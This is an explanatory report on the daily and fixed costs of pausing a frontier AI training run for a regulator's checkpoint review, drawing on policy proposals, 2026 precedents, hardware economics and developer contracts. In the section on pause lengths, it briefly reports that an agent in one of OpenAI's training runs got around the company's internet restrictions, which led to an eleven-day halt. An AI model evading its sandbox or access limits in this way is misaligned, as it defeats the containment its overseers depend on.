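# The cost of idling a frontier training cluster during a regulator's checkpoint review

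## What a checkpoint review stops, and for how long

In a checkpoint review, a regulator or an international body with similar powers approves the training of an AI model in stages, and its examiners test the partly trained model at an agreed stage before the developer may continue. Proposals for such reviews concern "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Training one occupies tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs) for weeks or months. If the run has to stop during the review, the developer still bears the cost of the chips and buildings, and it gets its model later. In its simplest form, the cost of the stop is a daily rate multiplied by the number of days.

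### Thousands of chips in step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's output was, and calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

One accelerator that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Fifty thousand of them would take about 58 days if none broke down.

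To train a model quickly, engineers divide both the batch and the model among the chips. Each chip computes its share, the chips exchange results over a fast network, and every copy of the weights receives the same update. The next step usually begins only when the slowest chip has sent its results. A developer therefore cannot pause only part of such a run. If it stops a tenth of the chips, the other nine tenths sit idle until engineers have rearranged the work.

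One broken chip can hold up all the rest for the same reason, so developers save checkpoints frequently. A checkpoint holds what the run needs to resume: the weights, the optimizer's memory (running averages that help set how far each weight moves next), the position in the training data, and the state of the random-number generators. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone take about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two averages per weight, and these, together with a more precise copy of the weights, add about 12 terabytes. The developer needs that additional data to resume training properly, but examiners who only want to run the model do not.

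Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous dataset. The cluster compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, and the model takes no actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or tracking down a fact. A grader scores the attempts, and the cluster updates the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in RL goes into inference, which means running the model to generate output, in this case the attempts.

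During reinforcement learning (RL), a model's attempts at a task often involve tools. A half-trained model may execute code it has written or send queries over a network, so an RL run can do damage while it is still in progress, whereas pretraining on fixed text hardly can. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) counted frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk workloads for this reason. A reviewer might therefore want to stop RL and let pretraining continue, and stopping RL need not cost the same as stopping pretraining.

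### Staged approval in one detailed proposal

The report *Certified Safe* (August 2024) adapts the American procedure for certifying aircraft types to frontier AI. Its rules cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations in training. A hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, supervises five phases, from first ideas to the period after release. Each phase ends in a gate, which the developer may not pass until the agency has approved a document or an action. For most projects of this size, a Board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts makes the decisions.

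A developer needs a Training Authorization before it can start training. To get one, it must describe the model's design and data, its safety measures and the security of its data centres, and submit a timetable that includes the number of operations in the run. It must also forecast the model's capabilities at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each forecast. It may base these forecasts on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute and data used in a run and the model's error. If the agency cannot verify the reasoning, it will probably refuse the authorization.

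Once training begins, the developer tests the model at checkpoints and compares the results with its own forecast. Tests that need little compute can run very often, and the full suite less often. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so testers first have to draw out its abilities, for instance by fine-tuning the saved copy (a short extra round of training on a narrower task). An estimate of a review's length has to include the time this takes.

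Results inside the tolerance range change nothing. If they fall outside it, the developer must revise its forecasts for the rest of the run, and if the revised forecasts point to much stronger capabilities, it must also tighten safety and security. The Board may force a pause only in extreme cases, or if it judges that the run would probably not have been authorized on the revised forecasts. *Certified Safe* gives one example of an extreme case, a model that reaches state-of-the-art performance a third of the way through training, with substantial improvement still to come. The clause that lets the Board pause a run does not limit how many days the pause can last.

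*Certified Safe* places its fixed gates before and after training, and training continues by default between them. This is milder than a full hold, in which training stops at a set point every time and stays stopped until the reviewer decides, even if the test results look ordinary. A developer can put a full hold in its schedule, but to estimate the delay under *Certified Safe*, it has to multiply the length of a pause by the chance of one. A one-in-ten chance of a 30-day pause, for example, has the same expected length as a certain three-day stop. The developer has some control over that chance through its forecasts. Forecasts that are too low risk a pause, while forecasts that are too high require the developer to pay for safeguards it does not need.

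*Certified Safe* also proposes saving calendar time by having the agency and the developer draft the release requirements during training, since a run lasts only several months. In aviation, the agency and the manufacturer settle the requirements before anyone tests the aircraft.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on nuclear arms control to propose a related structure. Regulators might eventually approve individual training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Independent evaluators would test the model throughout training, the model would have to pass another check before release, and an International AI Agency would monitor the national regimes. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. That is plausible for paperwork and testing but less obviously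 so for a halt because, as Belfield also notes, the most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time.

### The law in late 2026

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the main federal instrument in the United States, deals with models before release and creates no hold point in training. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The order does not authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

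The order gave the responsible departments 60 days to devise a classified benchmark for identifying covered models and a voluntary programme for their developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has older voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. Those tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

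The system may not be fully voluntary in practice. Mondaq's commentary warns that a developer who stays out may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation, and Conner's title calls the system "de facto" licensing. The US government can also shut down a model without a licensing law. De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order kept Anthropic's frontier models shut down for nineteen days. That order applied to models already built, not to a training run under staged review. Still, a voluntary system does not guarantee that a developer will never be ordered to stop.

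The evidence for other jurisdictions is older. In September 2024, Belfield surveyed early rules and bills in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom, and sorted the demands on developers into four groups: notify the government before a frontier run, describe security measures, report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. None of these requires a developer to stop mid-run. Legislatures have been active since, so anyone preparing an estimate for a particular country should check whether its current statute requires a hold point.

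### How many days

The length of a checkpoint review for an American training run therefore has to be estimated by analogy. One comparison is with the time governments have allowed for some reviews or spent on them. OpenAI has also stopped training voluntarily, which offers another.

The executive order sets a ceiling of 30 days, and an evaluator may need less. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day window. While the framework was still being prepared, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through what De Mooy calls a two-week gated rollout, in which only approved organizations had access. De Mooy criticizes the process for having no published criteria or defined timelines, so those two weeks are a weak guide to the next case.

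Drug regulation offers a longer record. *Certified Safe* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration takes up to 30 days to review an application to begin a phase of clinical trials. For new drugs, Congress gave the agency 60 days in 1938 to refuse an unsafe product and raised that to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. This is only one agency, and reviewing a file on a finished drug is different from reviewing a half-trained model. But the limit tripled after an accident, so an estimate for a regime that is supposed to last should include a scenario with a long review.

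OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are technically closer to a checkpoint review, since they stopped actual training. After a security incident in July and early signs that its unreleased model Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, the company paused for two weeks the RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued.

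OpenAI held back its larger runs for more than two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, but the company did not say when that hold began. OpenAI had paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and teams resumed gradually as they moved to safer systems. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

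When jobs resume at different times, multiplying the full daily rate by the days until the last job resumes overstates the cost. It is better to count effective days, weighting each day by the share of the cluster's training that is stopped. If all training stops for five days and half of it stays stopped for ten more, the stop lasts fifteen calendar days but counts as ten effective days.

The September pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company stopped that run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes a company statement that it had "subsequently decided" to pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluation and tool-using inference. RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI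 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter, since it began after OpenAI stopped the first run. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

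OpenAI decided not to resume training the model whose run caused the trouble. If a reviewer permanently refuses approval, the developer must write off the work since the last usable checkpoint. A count of idle days doesn't include that loss, so an estimate should list it separately, with its own probability.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence of how long a stop can last, but they were all partial and self-imposed, and none was a regulatory review. Engineers spent much of the time on repairs, isolating workloads from the internet, extending monitoring and attacking their own systems to find holes. A regulator's examiners would spend their time testing the model, and repairs would extend the stop only if the tests went badly. If an examination takes 14 days and one review in five leads to another 14 days of repairs, the expected stop is 16.8 days. OpenAI could also restart as soon as it was satisfied,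 and it had good reason to hurry because it was paying for the delay. A regulator wouldn't bear that cost, so without a deadline in the rules, its reviews could easily run longer than these pauses did.

### The example run

In a hypothetical example, a training run uses 50,000 accelerators valued at $3 per chip-hour (one accelerator available for one hour). That is 1.2 million chip-hours a day, worth $3.6 million. The run takes 100 days, and a 14-day review begins at day 50. These round figures don't describe any actual cluster, contract or rule. Fourteen days matches OpenAI's RL pause and is towards the low end of the precedents.

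| Length of a full hold | Where the length comes from | The run finishes on | Accelerator time during the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | day 111 | $39.6 million |
| 14 days | OpenAI's RL pause; the GPT-5.6 rollout | day 114 | $50.4 million |
| 19 days | The shutdown of Anthropic's models | day 119 | $68.4 million |
| 30 days | The US limit on pre-release access | day 130 | $108 million |
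| 90 days | The longer US window, since dropped | day 190 | $324 million |

The last column gives the cost of the accelerators assuming they run no other work during the review. It excludes the cost of restarting training and any loss to the developer from finishing late.

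## The daily cost of an idle cluster

The $3.6 million a day in the example run depends on the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Estimators have two standard ways to set this price. The ownership method adds up what the cluster costs its owner, and the rental method uses what a customer would pay for the same hours. For 50,000 accelerators, the two estimates can easily differ by more than a million dollars a day, so it is hard to judge an estimate without knowing which method was used.

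### What the cluster costs its owner

An accelerator can't train anything on its own. It sits in a server along with processors and memory, a network links the servers, and a building provides electricity and cooling. The ownership method takes the purchase price of all this and spreads it over the years for which each part is useful. It then adds the cost of the money tied up in the cluster, the electricity, and the staff who keep it running:

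*daily ownership cost = (equipment price ÷ its useful life in years + building price ÷ its useful life in years + yearly cost of capital + yearly electricity + yearly operations) ÷ 365*

Most of the daily cost is carrying cost, which the owner pays whether or not the cluster is computing. Only part of the electricity cost depends on what the chips are doing.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, applied a narrower version of the method to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They multiplied the price of a chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A $10,000 chip therefore needs about $10,000 of other hardware.

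They didn't assume a fixed useful life. Instead, they let the value of the hardware fall at the rate at which newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, hardware is worth about 72% of its price after one year, 52% after two and 38% after three. The hardware cost of a training run is the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

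*hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32*

A year has 8,760 hours, and the yearly rate of loss is 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). The formula applies equally well to a pause, because newer chips keep coming to market while the old ones sit idle. The study calculates the cost of electricity by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the average fraction of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

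On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also give a lower energy share of 2 to 6%, but that is a share of the cost of developing the whole model, including earlier experiments and the pay and equity of research staff. They found that research staff alone account for 29 to 49% of that total in the four models they examined. Researchers are still paid during a pause, but they can analyse results or work on something else, so their pay doesn't belong in the cost of an idle cluster and the 9% energy share is the better starting point.

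Even 9% is probably somewhat high as a share of a cluster's full cost, because the study leaves out the building, data-centre staff and loan interest. Its data also end in 2023.

A pause, like a training run, uses up part of the hardware's life, so it should be charged only that share of the purchase price. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, by the same study's estimate, while the final training run cost about $40 million in lost hardware value and energy.

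### A worked estimate with recent hardware

Figures for recent purchase prices are rougher. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* cites industry estimates from October 2025 that put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, or $50 per watt of capacity. Chips account for about $35 billion of that total.

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At $50 a watt, each accelerator and its share of everything around it costs $70,000, of which $49,000 falls under "chips".

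"Chips" here almost certainly means more than bare chips. In the cost shares from Cottier and colleagues, the rest of the servers and the network together cost slightly more than the chips. If bare chips cost $35 billion, the complete equipment would cost over $70 billion, far more than the whole data centre is supposed to cost. The estimate below therefore uses $49,000 for the complete equipment and the other $21,000 for the building with its power and cooling systems.

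The cost of capital is harder to estimate because it depends on the borrower. In a recent example, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) to its chip supplier Broadcom to cover lease payments. The standard rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report. The notes may cost Anthropic more than the stated rate because the right to convert also has value. A large cloud company can probably borrow at a lower rate.

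The estimate applies 9% to half the purchase price, because equipment that loses value steadily is worth half its price on average over its life. The remaining inputs are assumptions: a life of five years for the equipment and 15 years for the building, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $1,000 per accelerator per year for operations staff and repairs.

| Part of the cost | Per accelerator per year | 50,000 accelerators per day |
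|---|---|---|
| Equipment, $49,000 over 5 years | $9,800 | $1.34 million |
| Building, power and cooling, $21,000 over 15 years | $1,400 | $0.19 million |
| Capital, 9% on half the purchase price | $3,150 | $0.43 million |
| Electricity, 1.4 kilowatts all year | about $1,000 | $0.14 million |
| Operations staff and repairs | $1,000 | $0.14 million |
| Total | about $16,350 | $2.24 million |

The total is $1.87 per chip-hour. Electricity makes up 6% of that, or 9% of equipment and electricity alone, which is close to the older study's figure. At this rate, 20,000 accelerators cost about $0.9 million a day and 100,000 cost about $4.5 million.

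Scaling up the cost this way is reasonably safe. Larger clusters need an extra layer of network switches, but in the reference design that Cottier and colleagues used, this raised the network's share of hardware cost only from 19% to 20%.

Some estimates are much lower because they count only the depreciation of the chips, as in the first row of the table. For 50,000 accelerators, this method can give $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day, a range that includes the table's $1.34 million for equipment. That is a plausible estimate of depreciation, but it leaves out the building, capital, power and staff, which add $0.9 million a day here. Over a 14-day review, the chip-only range comes to $18 million to $21 million, while the full ownership cost is $31 million.

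The daily cost also depends on the type of accelerator. Chips newer than those in Colossus 1 tend to draw more power and cost more each. At the same $50 a watt, an accelerator that takes up 2 kilowatts instead of 1.4 costs $100,000, and idling 50,000 of them costs about $3.1 million a day. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so a given run would need fewer of them. An estimate should therefore state which chip the run in question uses and how many.

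### How long the equipment stays useful

Equipment is the largest item in the table, and its useful life is a matter of judgement. The shorter the life, the more each idle day costs:

| Useful life of the equipment | 20,000 accelerators, per day | 50,000 accelerators, per day | 100,000 accelerators, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.25 million | $3.13 million | $6.27 million |
| 4 years | $1.03 million | $2.58 million | $5.15 million |
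| 5 years | $0.90 million | $2.24 million | $4.48 million |
| 6 years | $0.81 million | $2.02 million | $4.03 million |

Going from six years to three raises the daily cost by more than half, while raising the interest rate from 9% to 13% adds only about $0.19 million a day for 50,000 accelerators.

The large cloud companies disagree about how many years to depreciate servers over. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by depreciating servers too slowly, given that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips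 stay productive that long.

A chip can run for six years and still lose most of its value in three, because a newer chip does the same work for less money. Companies often move older chips from the largest training runs to smaller experiments or to serving users. The accounting dispute is over how much value to assign to those later years.

Lenders faced the same uncertainty in 2026. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must make up the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount. The same report cites an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, who said that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's GPUs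 because fewer customers can use them. The guarantee shows that the resale value was uncertain enough for a supplier to have to insure it, though it doesn't settle how long chips last.

For a frontier training run, when the hardware loses its value may matter more than how long it lasts. Straight-line depreciation spreads the loss evenly over five years, while the declining curve that Cottier and colleagues used puts more of it at the beginning. At an equipment price of $49,000 per accelerator, 50,000 accelerators lose $1.34 million in value per day under the straight-line method. Under the declining curve, they lose $2.16 million a day when new, $1.57 million after one year, and $1.14 million after two.

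Developers tend to put their largest runs on their newest hardware, so straight-line depreciation over five years probably understates what an idle day costs them. The money tied up in a new cluster is also close to the full purchase price, not half of it. Correcting for both raises the daily cost of idling a new cluster of 50,000 accelerators from $2.24 million to about $3.5 million.

### What the same hours would cost to rent

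The rental method needs much less data:

*daily rental value = number of accelerators × 24 × price per chip-hour*

Each extra dollar in the hourly price per accelerator adds $1.2 million to the daily cost of a 50,000-accelerator cluster. The table shows a range of prices because the price depends on the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract.

| Price per chip-hour | 20,000 accelerators, per day | 50,000 accelerators, per day | 100,000 accelerators, per day |
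|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.96 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| $3 | $1.44 million | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| $4 | $1.92 million | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the models in their study this way, using historical cloud prices for the chip each model ran on. The results were on average about twice as high as those of the ownership method. They recommend the ownership method when the necessary data are available, because most frontier developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements, so they don't pay public cloud prices.

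The rental price can reasonably be about twice the ownership cost, because it has to cover the building, the loans and the staff, which the ownership figures exclude. It also has to cover the hours when nobody rents the machine and leave the cloud company a profit. In the worked estimate above, equipment and electricity alone cost $1.23 per chip-hour. Doubling that gives about $2.50, so the $3 in the example run is plausible for this kind of hardware, if a little high. A signed contract would be far better evidence than this cross-check.

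Large published contracts rarely help with the hourly price because they don't say how many chips they cover. Under the first terms of its agreement with SpaceX, for example, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month. Dividing that by the 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 gives an upper limit of nearly $8 per chip-hour. The actual price per chip-hour can't be calculated because the agreement also covers capacity at Colossus II, according to the passage from SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the number of chips there isn't given.

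The daily cost also depends on the length of the rental. Anthropic buys most of its computing power well ahead and buys more at short notice when demand exceeds that capacity. The short-term capacity "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to the company's share prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The contract price therefore applies if a developer lets reserved chips stand idle, and the short-term price applies if it rents replacement capacity to make up for the lost days.

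Under both methods, a pause has a cost even if the developer has already bought or reserved the chips. The regulator's review doesn't change that spending, but it delays the next project. With a 14-day review, the example run occupies the cluster until day 114 instead of day 100, so the developer loses 14 days of whatever the cluster would have done next.

The rental price is the better measure when computing power is scarce, since it reflects what someone would pay to use the cluster for those 14 days. The ownership method is better for calculating what the developer spends to keep the idle cluster. If the developer has no further use for the cluster and can't rent it out, even the ownership figure overstates the loss, though it still appears in the accounts.

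The example run uses the rental value of $3.6 million a day. An owner that depreciates its hardware over five years would bear a cost of about $2.2 million a day, and an owner with new hardware about $3.5 million.

### How much electricity a pause saves

Electricity is the only large cost that falls when the chips are idle, and it doesn't fall to zero. Servers that are switched on still power their memory, processors, fans and network connections, and the accelerators draw some power while they wait for work. Cooling needs drop because the chips produce less heat, but pumps and power equipment still use some electricity.

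In the worked estimate, the electricity for 50,000 accelerators costs about $137,000 a day. The saving depends on how much the idle cluster still draws:

| Power draw when idle, as a share of working power | Electricity saved per day | Ownership cost per day after the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $55,000 | $2.19 million |
| 30% | $96,000 | $2.14 million |
| 10% | $123,000 | $2.12 million |
| 0% (everything switched off) | $137,000 | $2.10 million |

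These shares are assumptions. For a real cluster, the operator can read the idle draw from the site's electricity meters. A reviewer should ask for whole-building readings, because readings from the accelerators alone leave out the rest of the server and the cooling. Still, the idle draw hardly changes the total cost. Going from 60% to a complete shutdown saves another $82,000 a day, less than 4% of the ownership cost, and the developer would then have to restart tens of thousands of machines.

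Higher electricity prices would increase the saving. At 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the assumed price, an idle cluster drawing 30% of its working power would save $192,000 a day. That is 8% of the daily ownership cost, which would also rise, to about $2.4 million.

Some power costs are also fixed. A developer that pays for generators at its data centre saves on fuel during a pause but still has to pay for the generators. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generator commitments in late September 2026. Reuters said it could not independently verify that report.

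A developer that rents at an all-in hourly price may save nothing on electricity while the cluster is idle, because the data-centre owner keeps the savings unless the contract passes them on. The example run's $3.6 million therefore includes no deduction for power.

Idle chips also wear less, but the benefit is small. Cottier and colleagues left hardware failures out of their depreciation estimate because the effect seemed minor compared with the value chips lose as newer ones arrive, and that loss continues during a two-week pause.

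### Contracts that continue through a pause

Frontier developers mostly rent capacity under long contracts, which makes renting less flexible than it sounds. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer wants this protection, and the customer gets capacity that it might not find on the open market.

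Anthropic's preparations for its November 2026 stock-market listing made many of these terms public. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of its prospectus. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and about 80% of that was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage, according to the Reuters report, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

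Four of the partners together account for almost exactly the 80%. The total of $413.7 billion consists of commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom. Most of the rest was up to $84.5 billion for computing power from Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic could largely cancel the xAI commitment with 90 days' notice.

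The $518 billion is already out of date. Anthropic's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Much of that spending extends through 2045, so Observer warns against comparing the total directly with the earlier ten-year figure. The total is also incomplete. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that a filing eight days earlier excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

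The amount due soon gives a more useful daily estimate than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $194 million a day. Its actual computing and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was about $107 million a day, judging by the difference between its half-year and nine-month figures. The $3.6 million for the example run is about 3% of that $107 million.

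The contracts differ in ways that matter during a pause. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms from the public version of the prospectus, filed in October:

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion over five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't repair it |
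| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't repair it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | On a material breach that Microsoft doesn't repair, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Nothing in these summaries suggests that a regulator's order to stop training would release Anthropic from payment. The grounds for ending the contract are mostly failures by the supplier. A developer preparing an estimate would still need to read the full contract, which may contain clauses on government orders and events outside the parties' control.

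The Broadcom leases are the simplest case because rent accrues by the calendar, so each day of a pause costs a full day's rent. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic is also moving towards leasing chips directly and housing them in data centres that others operate on its behalf. Anthropic would then have separate commitments for the hardware and the building, and would have to keep paying both during a pause.

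Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay the difference. Two idle weeks in 2026 don't trigger any payment by themselves, because the pause moves the run's remaining chip-hours to a later date and the company has until 2036 to reach the minimum. If Amazon charged strictly by use, and let the developer return 50,000 accelerators for 14 days and then get them back, the pause would add nothing to the accelerator bill.

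The safe assumption is that a developer will pay the full contract price for reserved accelerators on every day of the pause. Anthropic records its computing expenses "as compute becomes available to us" and says its supply did not fluctuate with demand during the period, according to Tom's Hardware. The company also says its customers consistently want more compute than it has. If other developers are equally short, one of them would quickly take any capacity that a paused developer gave back.

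A minimum can also cancel out the saving from a pause. Suppose a developer avoids $50.4 million in usage charges during a 14-day pause and never makes up the lost use. If its total spending is below the contract's minimum, it has to pay the $50.4 million anyway when the supplier settles the account. The developer keeps the saving only to the extent that its other spending already meets the minimum.

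Of the five contracts in the table, only the SpaceX agreement lets Anthropic leave when the supplier is not at fault. Either party can end it on 90 days' notice. Anthropic signed it in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $41 million a day, with lower fees in May and June while capacity was still growing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same terms.

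Later amendments more than doubled that. Once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the fee will be around $3.1 billion a month, or $102 million a day. The fee covers all of Anthropic's work on those machines, and pausing one training run would idle only some of them. The estimated daily cost of a pause is therefore the daily fee multiplied by the share of the capacity that the paused run occupies. If the run used a tenth of the capacity, the cost would be about $10 million a day.

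The 90-day notice period for cancelling is too long to help with most reviews. A developer that gives notice on the first day of a 14-day hold still pays for all 14 days. It then pays for 76 more days of capacity, which it can use, before losing the cluster. Even in a 90-day hold, the contract would end just as the developer received permission to continue. Cancelling only makes sense if the developer expects the reviewer to refuse approval, or if it no longer needs the capacity for anything else.

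## Restart losses and the cost of finishing later

A hold also has a fixed cost, which the developer pays once, however long the examiners take. The developer has to save the run, stop it, start it again and replace any machine that fails during the restart. In the example run, cluster time is worth $150,000 an hour, or $2,500 a minute, so the fixed cost depends mostly on how long the restart takes.

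### Stopping and restarting the job

Developers often restart large runs, so there are good measurements of the time lost. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours, yet the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, according to Meta's figures as repeated in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, the average loss was at most 19 minutes per interruption.

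More recent runs lose less time per fault but have more faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that lost only 3 to 5% of its time. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total with eight GPUs to a server. Each took five to eight minutes. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Scaling these two rates to 50,000 GPUs gives about 14 to 40 interruptions a day, so one more restart for a regulator would hardly change the total.

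Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data over three months, about 17% of all incidents in the company's training jobs. A three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs still spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

A planned stop loses less work than a breakdown because the developer can save a checkpoint just before it. Meta's system normally saves one every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a breakdown can lose up to about 33 minutes of work. In ByteDance's tests, a conventional save halted training for only 7 to 13 seconds, and the company's newer method halted it for less than a tenth of a second.

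Restarting takes longer. First, the scheduling software assigns machines to the job, which took up to five minutes at Meta if the job had released all its GPUs. The GPUs then open network connections to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Next, the machines load the checkpoint and check their hardware. The first training step takes several minutes because the software must compile code and load the first batches of data. Salpekar and colleagues measured total restart times of up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs.

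ByteDance's figures are somewhat higher. A complete restart took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. If each doubling of the GPU count keeps adding the same amount of time, a restart on 50,000 GPUs would take about 16 minutes and cost $40,000 in the example run.

Both companies had worked hard to make restarts fast, and other developers may be much slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting just 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. An estimate should therefore use the developer's own restart logs, which will be plentiful if the run fails many times a day.

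### Machines that fail on restart

These measurements come from jobs that resumed within minutes. During a two-week hold, operators may have switched off some machines, updated them or assigned them to another job. Wan and colleagues note that the scheduler can assign degraded machines to a restarted job, which then fails again. If engineers also changed the code during the hold, it is harder to tell whether the code or a machine caused the failure.

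Spare machines solve most of this problem. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* reports that experienced suppliers keep 2 to 6% of their machines in reserve, while repairs without a ready spare typically take hours or days. The example cluster has 6,250 servers with eight accelerators each, so its reserve would be 125 to 375 servers. If 1% of the servers failed to return to service, the developer would need 63 spares.

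A run can also start without all its machines if engineers designed it to. Meta's newer system divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. If one group fails, the others continue, and the run loses 5 to 10% of its speed until the group returns. Salpekar and colleagues found that this design cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3.

Faults that produce wrong numbers without an error message are harder to deal with. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven machines caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, and tracing the causes took between several hours and several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines causing one such fault. A developer can do some of this testing during the hold and remove faulty machines from the cluster before approval arrives.

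The table lists the cost of several outcomes for the example run. The times in the first and third rows are based on the measurements above, and the others are assumptions.

| What happens after approval | Time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The job restarts at the first attempt | 16 minutes | $40,000 |
| The job needs five attempts | 80 minutes | $200,000 |
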